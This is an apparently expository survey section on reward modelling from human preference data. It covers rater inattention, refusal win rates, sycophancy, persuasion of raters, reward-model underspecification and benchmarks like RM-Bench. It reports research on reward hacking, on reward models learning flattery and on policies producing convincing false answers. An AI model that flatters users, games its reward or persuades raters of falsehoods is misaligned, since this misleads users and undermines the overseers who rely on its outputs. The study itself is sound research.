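Tone is harder to isolate than formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The paper compared their majority choice with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data.

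The reward models and people mostly agreed on list structure. The models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and differed from the human majority in about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, they differed from the majority in more than half of pairs. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

The training data may explain the gap. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. The figure for list structure was 65.5%. A reward model can learn from this that jargon predicts winning, but in ordinary pairs jargon often comes with other qualities, perhaps including detail and expertise. When Bharadwaj and colleagues varied jargon on its own, people did not share the models' preference for it. Existing data can therefore measure precisely how often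 responses with jargon win without showing whether raters like the jargon itself. The claim that datasets measure style well holds for formatting but is weaker for tone.

Their finding that models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases probably overstates the problem. If 60% of people would prefer one response, a majority of three raters will still pick the other about 35% of the time, and a model that always chose the more popular response would appear wrong in those cases. The opposite signs of the two correlations are better evidence, since noise in the human votes would shrink a correlation but would not normally reverse it.

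How much a dataset favors sycophancy also depends on who labels it. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. Proprietary language model judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Replacing human raters with such judges, as UltraFeedback did with GPT-4, may add a bias toward sycophancy that people don't have.

Comparisons of single responses can't reveal some drawbacks of style. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that papers on language technology used the phrase "rather than" about seven times as often in 2026 as in 2019. Raters and open reward models favour the phrase. The researchers conjecture that raters reward it when they see it once, but that it becomes annoying when repeated throughout a long text. If they are right, labels on single short responses can't capture that annoyance, however many raters provide them.

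### Refusal: clear preferences in opposite directions

If ordinary datasets measured caution only weakly, refusing a request should have a small or uncertain effect on win rates. In fact its effects are among the largest that Movva and colleagues found. The preprint of their study, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), lists the features in all seven datasets, including these:

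| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs where it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
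| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

These shares are far above the 2% of pairs that differed in accuracy in the earlier example. If 16% of the pairs in a dataset of 50,000 differ in a feature, a win rate estimated from those 8,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.6 points. For Arena's formatting preference, where 45% of pairs differ, the standard error would be about 0.3 points. Both errors are far smaller than the effects of 31 and 19 points, so on Arena at least, the labels measure the preference about refusal nearly as well as the preference about headings and lists.

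These datasets also measure a preference that most developers would not want. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, they found correct refusals of toxic requests losing to responses that fulfilled them. This is not very surprising, because Arena users vote on their own prompts, and someone who asks for sexual or violent fiction presumably wants it. A separate feature, avoiding sexual descriptions, carried a 14-point penalty. The penalty was the same after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so dislike of being refused does not fully explain the preference.

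A reward model trained on these votes learned the preference. It chose correctly on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, where random guessing would score 25%. Its score rose well above chance after the researchers reversed the labels on the most extreme pairs.

Raters for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have the opposite preference, and their labels also show it clearly. Developers therefore have good measurements of what several groups want on refusal, but the groups disagree. The claim that preference data measure style well and safety badly does not hold for refusal.

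A narrower version of the thesis may still be true. Arena users voted against refusals to write, for example, a comic script about a cartoon character's indigestion and a story about a woman's "forbidden" attraction to her dog. The 31 points are an average over requests like these and much more dangerous ones, so they do not show how quickly the value of refusing rises with the danger of the request. A developer needs to know that to set a sensible threshold. Estimating it would require a dataset with enough pairs of refused and fulfilled requests at each of many levels of danger.

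Caution about harm is also separate from caution about facts. HH-RLHF raters favour refusing violent requests but penalise expressions of uncertainty by 14 points. An answer that expressed uncertainty about the paracetamol limit and recommended asking a pharmacist might well lose to a confident guess. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these labels could learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether, when raters may only have wanted an answer where one was possible.

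### What pooling does to the reward

Developers commonly train on a combination of datasets. RLHFlow-Preference, one collection that Zhang and colleagues examined, contains 700,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and several other datasets. Reddit users favor flippant jokes while HH-RLHF annotators disfavor them, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this disagreement.

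A rough calculation for refusal treats Arena's −31 points and HH-RLHF's 14 points in favour of refusing as opposite values of one preference, and weights each by the share of pairs where it arises (16% and 9%). The two cancel when about a fifth of the mixture comes from Arena. The pooled reward penalises refusals if Arena's share is higher than that and favours them if it is lower. The real break-even point could be quite different, because Arena's feature covers refusals of every kind and effects on win rates don't simply add. But some such point exists, so a developer who chose the proportions to improve scores on maths or chat would have unintentionally set how much the reward favours or penalises refusals.

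A large reward model could partly avoid this by learning to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. It could then penalise refusals on prompts that look like Arena's and reward them on prompts that look like HH-RLHF's. Its score for refusing a new dangerous request would then depend on which dataset the request's wording happened to resemble.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions she had. The paper shows that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the alternatives.

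This rule can give the highest reward to one response even when most raters prefer another. Suppose a dataset contains three responses to a risky request: full instructions, a refusal with an explanation, and a curt refusal. Sixty per cent of raters rank them in that order. The other 40% put the explained refusal first, the curt refusal second and the instructions last. The instructions beat each refusal 60% of the time. The explained refusal beats the instructions only 40% of the time but beats the curt refusal every time, for an average of 70%. If raters compare every pair equally often, the explained refusal gets the highest fitted reward. Without the curt refusal in the dataset, the instructions would get it. So the choice of which responses to sample can determine which group's first choice gets the highest reward, even when the raters and their opinions stay the same.

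Disagreement among raters also changes the estimated tradeoffs. Suppose every rater gives style a weight of 1, while half give caution a weight of 4 and half give it −2. The average weight on caution is 1, the same as for style. When two responses differ only by one unit of caution, the first half of the raters choose the more cautious one 98% of the time and the second half 12%, so it wins 55% of the time overall. In a Bradley-Terry model, a 55% win rate corresponds to a caution weight of only 0.2. The estimated style weight is still 1, because the raters agree about style. In the pooled reward, one unit of style therefore counts as much as five units of caution, even though the raters' average weights are equal.

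Pooling shrinks the weights most on the features people disagree about most. Refusal looks like one of those features, at least between datasets.

The *sign estimator* is meant to correct this distortion by replacing the logistic loss with a classification loss, which depends only on whether the reward model scores the rater's chosen response higher. The best fit then matches the majority's choice on as many pairs as possible. In the example, a majority chooses the more cautious response as long as it gives up less than one unit of style for each unit of caution, which is the correct average tradeoff. This works because the raters' weights are symmetric around their average. If a small group cared intensely about caution and everyone else mildly disliked it, the majority's choices would no longer reveal the average. Even a correct average may be a poor guide when half the raters want a refusal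 and the other half want the instructions.

Datasets that record who made each choice let researchers see such splits. Movva and colleagues used one, Community Alignment, to estimate how much each preference varied from person to person. It was the only one of the seven datasets with enough labels per rater for this analysis. The most divisive feature by far was writing in paragraphs instead of lists, which raters disliked overall but an estimated 18% preferred. The Arena and HH-RLHF labels show that the two groups of raters differ about refusal, but not how much people within each group agree.

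## Why raters' labels say little about accuracy and persuasion

A difference in accuracy can affect raters' choices only if they notice it, so a dataset can contain many pairs that differ in accuracy and still reveal little about how much accuracy matters. Suppose raters split evenly between two equally polished answers to the paracetamol question. Both answers may give the correct limit of 4 grams, or one may give 8 grams and the raters don't know which is right. The Bradley-Terry model infers a reward gap of zero whether the answers are equally good or raters can't tell that one is much worse.

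### Attention as a multiplier

*Attention Limited Reward Learning*, by Wenqian Xing, offers a simple model of hidden differences. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in reward between two responses as raters would judge it with all the relevant facts in view, and let $p$ be the probability that they choose the first response. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + k\,\Delta, \qquad k \ge 0$$

The left side is the log-odds, and $k$ is the raters' attention to the difference. The default, $b$, is a preference for one response that is unrelated to the difference, such as a habit of picking the first one or the one with a familiar layout. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where $k = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the log-odds equal the reward gap.

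The idea comes from rational inattention, a theory in economics that treats information as something people need effort to acquire. The attention a rater gives to something is the inverse of the effort needed to assess it. A rater sees bullet points at a glance, but to check a drug dose she has to know it already or look it up. The theory motivates the equation but doesn't strictly imply it, so the model is only as good as its fit to real raters.

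When raters' attention is low, it takes more labels to learn the true gap $\Delta$. One label gives $k^2p(1-p)$ of information about $\Delta$, so at attention 0.3 and a similar split it gives only 9% as much as at full attention. If the true gap is 1, a majority vote of 11 fully attentive raters picks the better response 95% of the time. Matching that reliability takes about 120 raters at attention 0.3, and no number is enough at zero. Labels are normally most informative when raters split evenly, but they are close to coin flips when the split is even because raters can't see the difference.

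Developers could correct for low attention if they knew how low it was, but they can estimate only the sum $b + k\Delta$ from the labels. In the original paracetamol pair, 73% of raters chose the polished answer with the wrong dose, which makes the log-odds 1. Perhaps these raters take everything in and judge that answer better by 1. Or perhaps they would judge it worse by 5 if they knew the facts, but their attention to the dose is 0.2 and the layout adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing it. Both accounts predict 73%. Xing proves that, with suitable defaults, any reward is consistent with any set of choice probabilities. If defaults are ruled out, the majority's choice shows which response in each pair is better, but not by how much.

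The proof allows each pair its own level of attention and its own default, which makes the model flexible enough to fit almost any labels. If attention were the same for every pair and defaults were zero, the labels would still reflect the tradeoffs, much as they do when noise affects every pair equally. The labels distort the tradeoffs when raters see some features more easily than others.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

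In Xing's main example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. They could be answers about paracetamol. Answer A gives the right limit and mentions that many cold remedies also contain the drug, in one plain paragraph. Answer B gives the right limit in bold with a warning never to exceed it. Answer C puts the limit at 8 grams. Raters easily see C's error when B's bold warning is beside it, but often miss it when they compare C with A.

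| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Raters who choose the better answer | Gap in the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.1 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 1.0 |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.1 |

(Attention above 1 means that raters choose more consistently than the Bradley-Terry model would predict from the true gap.)

The majority is right about every pair, yet the fitted reward ranks B above A. In the fitted scores, A's lead over C must equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C. The log-odds for those last two pairs sum to 2.4, but the log-odds for A over C are only 0.4. Bradley-Terry fitting spreads this discrepancy over the three pairs, and the adjustment to A's small lead over B is large enough to reverse it. The example assumes that developers sample the three pairs equally often. If most of the comparisons were between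 A and B, the fitted ranking would be correct.

When log-odds fail to add up like this, they contain what Xing calls a cyclic component, which no single score per item can reproduce. In 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models, this component made up 4.2% of the total squared size of the log-odds. Simulated votes with no true cycles gave an average of 2.5%, and a share of 4.2% or more would be rare without true cycles (p = 0.008).

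This is rather weak evidence of inattention. As Xing points out, the votes combine many prompts and many voters, which can create cycles even if every voter is fully attentive. For example, one model might win on coding questions and another on poetry. The result weakens to p = 0.06 if each tie counts as half a win. The misfit is also tiny, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, so one score per model describes the votes very well.

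A second dataset in the paper shows more directly that people differ in how strongly a real difference affects their choices. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of the true difference in closeness on their choices varied sixfold across people. Eyesight presumably explains some of this variation, and judging angles is very different from judging medical advice.

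### A precise estimate of the wrong tradeoff

If raters give accuracy the same small weight in every pair, the log-odds still add up across pairs and the Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly. The test for cycles would therefore miss this distortion, which is the one that matters most for accuracy.

In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, style always differs, accuracy differs in 200, and the true weights are 0.5 on style and 1 on accuracy. Suppose raters give style their full attention but give accuracy only 0.3 of their full attention. They then choose as if accuracy had a weight of 0.3, and the reward model learns that weight. The standard error of the accuracy weight is still about 0.14. The estimated ratio of the accuracy weight to the style weight is 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 1.15.

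The true ratio is 2, well outside that interval. With fully attentive raters, the interval of 1.4 to 2.6 was wide but contained the true ratio. A million pairs labeled by the quick raters would narrow their interval to between 0.54 and 0.66, which still excludes 2. This error is bias, and more labels don't reduce it. Pairs where only accuracy varies don't reduce it either if the same raters label them just as quickly.

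The biased reward gives accuracy a positive weight, so if the model can recognise the error, it will always score the correct answer above an equally polished wrong one. Individual raters in the example pick the correct answer only 57% of the time. However, the biased reward can misrank answers when the more accurate one is less polished. An answer that is one unit more accurate and one unit less polished should score 0.5 higher than the alternative, but the fitted reward scores it 0.2 lower.

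### What raters miss

The value of 0.3 is invented, but crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, can miss most of the factual errors in the answers they check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them themselves.

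| Instruction to the model | Answers where crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers where the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every mark was correct, the crowdworkers caught only about a tenth of the errors in the authoritative answers, compared with a fifth in the ordinary answers and rather more than half in the cautious ones. The researchers' figures come from roughly 60 answers per instruction, so each could easily be off by 5 points or more. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither the sample size nor the difference in length comes close to explaining a gap of 22 points. In terms of the attention model, an assertive tone makes raters pay less attention to the errors it accompanies.

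In an earlier part of the study, a separate group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. But that comparison relied on other crowdworkers to mark the errors. If they missed errors in many answers, the comparison understates how much raters mind an error once they see it.

Raters miss errors even when they can check the source text. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), annotators reviewed possible errors that a language model had suggested in 500 summaries, all labelled by an existing dataset as consistent with their source texts. They found inconsistencies in 128. Raters also mark errors that aren't there. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 errors that crowdworkers had marked in machine-written text and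 judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, although the crowdworkers had passed a qualification task. Like missed errors, these false marks reduce the weight that a fitted reward model gives to accuracy, because they penalise accurate responses.

The difficulty extends beyond facts to empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares crowdworkers' ratings of empathy with experts' ratings and reports a median agreement of 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

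### Agreement with the user

A wrong answer may be harder to reject when it repeats what the user already believes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF by 23 features, then predicted raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred. But no feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also tended to favor truthful responses.

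But users are often right, and agreeing with them is then correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to grade how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They took the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In the same order, it was 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points for valid factual claims, and 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

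Much of the raters' preference for agreement in these results is a preference for responses that agree with users who are right, which is evidence against the idea that raters everywhere like flattery. Chatbot Arena's voters are the clearest exception. Their preference for agreement grows with the stakes, from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, the preference falls from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rise.

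A reward model could still learn flattery from raters who don't want it. If raters prefer responses that agree with the user mainly when the user is right, their labels leave it unclear whether they are rewarding agreement or correctness. The same ambiguity arises when confidence and accuracy vary together. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that reward models can learn flattery this way, and suggest reweighting the data so that agreeing responses aren't preferred when the user needs correcting.

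### When the response changes the rater's mind

A rater who misses an error in a drug dose has no view about the dose. If the response includes a convincing argument for the wrong dose, she comes to believe it is right and sincerely prefers that response. Her label is supposed to measure the response, but the response has changed the judgement behind the label. This makes persuasion harder to measure than accuracy. Careful reading doesn't always protect against it, because careful raters are also the ones who follow the argument.

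In the attention model, persuasion affects labels by shifting the default. Suppose a false answer has a true reward 1 lower than the correct one, attention is 0.3, and the false answer's arguments add 0.8 to the log-odds that a rater chooses it. Then 62% of raters choose it, and a majority vote of five raters chooses it 72% of the time. Voting removes mistakes that raters make independently, but it reinforces mistakes they share, such as those caused by reading the same persuasive argument.

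*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same point about stress and other working conditions that affect many raters at once. It notes that quality checks based on agreement between raters don't remove a bias the raters share. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it but reports no data, though its statistical argument holds for any shared bias.

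Sharma and colleagues tested persuasion using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with it and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers without internet access then compared this answer with a truthful one that explained the mistake. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explaining why, it scored the false one higher in 95% of all cases.

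The raters in this experiment did not hold the misconceptions, and a user who did might be easier to convince. But raters probably fall for false answers less often in an ordinary dataset, where few answers are the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. Like the experiment, policy optimisation searches for high-scoring answers, so the experiment may be a better guide to what a trained policy would produce than to what is in the data. Researchers have since tried training models to convince raters.

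Suppose one response convinces a rater with sound evidence and another convinces her with a misleading statistic. She usually can't tell from the response itself that the statistic is misleading. Unless she knows, both look to her like good arguments, and she may well prefer the more forceful one. Her labels can then show very precisely how much she likes a convincing argument without giving any evidence of what she would give up for an honest one.

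### Better conditions for raters

Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they paid £0.60 for each pair of responses, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two whole responses for seven kinds of error. Few people could have looked up every claim in that time, so these workers' labels don't show that people can't judge accuracy.

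In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), crowdworkers had the easier task of judging the accuracy of single sentences from Gemini responses, and they could research them online. Their individual verdicts were correct 75.1% of the time, and majority verdicts 80.6%. These figures combine missed errors with false alarms, so they don't translate directly into a value for attention. The crowdworkers checked about 25 sentences an hour, so checking two responses of ten sentences each would take around 48 minutes. Ordinary raters can check facts fairly well, but doing so takes far longer than giving an ordinary preference label.

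Raters' expertise seems to help too. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes from users of AI systems that search the web, and found that they favoured responses with more citations. According to *SciArena* (2025), they did so whether or not the sources supported the claims. *SciArena*'s own raters were researchers, who clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Their preference for longer responses was also weaker, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33 in *Search Arena*.

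In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the researchers' comparisons. Holding length and content constant, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in citations lowered a response's chance of winning by 3.5 points, while a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8. The researchers could open the sources and were judging questions about scientific literature, so expertise may not be the only reason they differed from the public. Still, this is good evidence that raters don't inevitably prefer responses that merely look well supported.

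A cheaper change is to have raters check a response for specific errors before they give it an overall score. Hosking and colleagues had one group do this and another give only the score. Errors correlated more strongly with the first group's scores. The comparison doesn't show how many more errors that group noticed, but it suggests that overall scores reflect accuracy more when raters have just had to think about it.

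AI raters have some of the same limits. Hou and colleagues tested four language models as judges without access to the sources. All four favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers did, and two strongly favoured longer responses. An AI rater with a search tool can do much better. The one Jain and colleagues built was correct on 87.7% of sentences, more than the human majority. People were still more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%). Having people judge only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

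For facts that someone can look up, then, the limit comes mostly from the rating protocol. But existing labels from hurried or uninformed raters are still biased, and developers can't correct them without outside evidence of how much those raters noticed. Persuasion is harder to deal with, because a tool that helps raters may also persuade them. When Jain and colleagues showed people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence avoided this and brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%, but this help stopped working once raters had gained practice.

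## Reward models that agree on the test set and disagree elsewhere

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response raters chose in pairs it didn't train on. Weak identification hardly affects this number, because held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and lack the same kinds of comparisons. In the earlier example, the two responses differed in accuracy in only 2% of the 10,000 pairs. Two reward models with a style weight of 0.5 and accuracy weights of 0.7 and 1.3 would rank only about 15 of another 10,000 such pairs differently. But they would disagree every time a wrong answer scored two units higher on style than a correct one, and a policy in training could produce many such answers.

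The sign of weak identification is therefore that reward models with nearly equal held-out accuracy score new kinds of response differently. Machine learning researchers call this *underspecification*.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, produced such a group of reward models on purpose. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of web text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

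The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and writing news summaries consistent with the article. The first two had human preference labels. For the third, the reward came from a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

The table shows results for the largest models on the two preference tasks. The reward rows use best-of-64 selection for summaries and best-of-32 for dialogue.

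| | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy (± standard deviation across models) | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 |
| Two models pick the same best response of 16, same pretraining seed | 57% | 55% |
| The same, different pretraining seeds | 40% | 44% |
| Average reward without selection | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Reward of the selected response, according to the model that selected it | 2.88 | 2.29 |
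| According to models with the same pretraining seed | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| According to models with different pretraining seeds | 2.35 | 1.96 |

Reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, although their held-out accuracies were almost identical. When other models scored the response that one model had selected, the gain was still about 76% as large on summaries and about 81% as large on dialogue.

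Equally accurate reward models can still disagree on the held-out pairs. Two models that are each right on 69% of pairs could make the same choice on as few as 38% of them. Eisenstein and colleagues found better evidence that new responses cause the disagreement. During reinforcement learning on the summary task, they had the reward models rank new samples from the policy every 2,000 steps. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds.

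The large effect of pretraining fits the earlier account of what fills the gaps in the comparisons. A new fine-tuning seed changes details such as the order of the training pairs, while a new pretraining seed changes the representations that the reward model starts from. Fine-tuning seeds also mattered, especially in larger models. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed on the best of 16 summaries 70% of the time at the smallest size and 57% at the largest.

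### What ensembles fixed

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models and tried several ways of combining scores, including the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises responses that the models disagree about. Training on comparisons leaves each prompt's scores free to shift by a constant, so the researchers made scores comparable across models by adding a small penalty that pulled the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

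The ensembles helped. When a single reward model selected the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model rated that summary above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble of different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for one of different pretraining seeds. The choice of rule made little difference.

Diverse pretraining helped more in reinforcement learning, under conditions where a single reward model failed badly. In dialogue training with the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, the policy trained with a single reward model received an average reward of −0.35 from the larger model, compared with 0.04 for the fine-tuning ensemble and 1.22 for the pretraining ensemble. With a penalty four times as strong, all three scored between 1.4 and 1.5.

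But some faults remained in every ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the outputs were lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Training for factual consistency produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them, which made errors easier to avoid.

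The lists are the most telling case because several independently pretrained models rewarded them, even though lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. The labels therefore showed no obvious overall preference for lists, but they might have favoured them on some kinds of prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved far from the training data, into a region where all the models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

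### Why agreement is not evidence of identification

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the problem with a short calculation. Leaving aside constant offsets for each prompt, write the score that model $j$ gives a response as

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the models share, and $u_j$ is an error particular to one model. If these errors are independent, averaging $J$ models leaves an error with variance

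$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}$$

while the average squared disagreement between the models and their mean is

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$$

The shared error $c$ does not appear in the second expression because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. We can't recover it from the scores in any other way either, because moving part of $c$ into $q$ would leave every model's scores unchanged. If five reward models all score the 8-gram paracetamol answer about 1 higher than the correct one, their scores alone can't show whether the answer is better or all five have the same flaw, so someone has to look up the dose.

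In an audit of four judge models, Afrin and Shihab found that averaging the four reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent judges would. The true number may be higher than 1.5, because they measured error against another learned judge, whose own mistakes would look like errors shared by the other four. A later test used school maths questions, where answers can be checked. An average of five models picked a correct answer from 32 candidates for 10% of prompts, 2.8 percentage points more than single models did, although about 37% of prompts had a correct candidate.

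Reward models trained on preference data can share errors for several reasons. Every model fitted to hurried raters' labels learns to give accuracy too little weight. If the models start from the same pretrained network, they can also keep the same arbitrary weight on anything the comparisons don't measure. For example, if a linear reward's weights all start at zero, they stay at zero along any direction the comparisons give no information about, so all the runs agree perfectly on weights that the data never determined.

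Even when the data identify a weight only weakly, retraining with different seeds may not reveal the uncertainty. In the linear example, the accuracy weight had a standard error of 0.14, which describes how much the estimate would change with a new batch of labels. But retraining that model to convergence on the same labels gives the same estimate for every seed, so the spread between runs would be zero.

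### Newer reward models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that prior training has large effects on current open reward models. They had ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". Llama and Gemma themselves showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

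The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the difference narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. About 100,000 pairs from another dataset were enough to bring Llama and Gemma close together, but a model built on Qwen still differed from both. The narrowing suggests that the comparisons contain some information about these values, but not much. One-word answers are very unlike the responses in preference data, and the experiment changed the base model rather than the seed, so it doesn't show how much ordinary retraining would shift the scores.

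*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on a shared Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and found that they gave substantially different rewards to the same responses. Constant offsets didn't explain the differences, although differences in scale might explain some of them. Using several evaluators hasn't removed the errors they share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward from a group of evaluators kept rising late in training while the policy's true accuracy on maths problems fell.

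Some evidence suggests that training runs differ more in behaviour the reward doesn't score than in the ability it measures. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) retrained language models with rewards for success on checkable tasks. The runs differed much more in whether the models admitted failure than in how often they succeeded. In some cases, changes in low-level floating-point arithmetic changed this behaviour even with the same seed and data order. These were policies rather than reward models, and the strength of the instability varied between models, but admitting failure is close to the kind of honesty that preference data may measure poorly.

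### Benchmarks that separate style from substance

A held-out set can't show how a reward model trades style against accuracy if the two rarely conflict in it. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) creates this conflict deliberately. For the chat questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Matching every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. "Normal" accuracy is measured on the three comparisons where the styles match, "hard" accuracy on the three where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and "easy" accuracy on the three where the correct answer does.

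The best model overall in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The model could often identify the better answer, but extra length and formatting reversed its choice in many cases.

Two models with nearly the same average score can have opposite strengths. A reward model built on Qwen2 averaged 64.9%, and SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO, averaged 64.8%. But the Qwen2 model scored 90.7% on easy comparisons and 34.5% on hard ones, while SOLAR scored 57.5% and 69.4%.

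Across the top 20 models, normal accuracy ranged from 65% to 75% and hard accuracy from 33% to 69%, so the models seem to differ more in how they treat style than in how well they spot errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the thesis, because the models trained on different data and the ranges don't measure how precisely any one dataset determines either preference. Ranking by average score also selects for models with similar normal accuracy.

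*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The factuality set has 475 questions from real users. Some wrong answers contain natural mistakes, and others come from models told to make subtle ones. Two language models had to agree on whether each answer was accurate. The safety set has 450 prompts that test whether a reward model favours refusal and compliance where each is appropriate.

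In the published results, the 21 highest-ranked models scored between 67% and 87% on factuality and between 88% and 97% on safety. The top model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.6% on factuality and 96.7% on safety. But the reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Arena votes did far worse than chance on the same safety set.

The factuality scores are better than the thesis might suggest. They show that today's reward models can often recognise a wrong answer and score it lower. But they don't measure how large a difference in style would reverse that preference, because the factuality set, unlike RM-Bench, doesn't match answers for length and layout.

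### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

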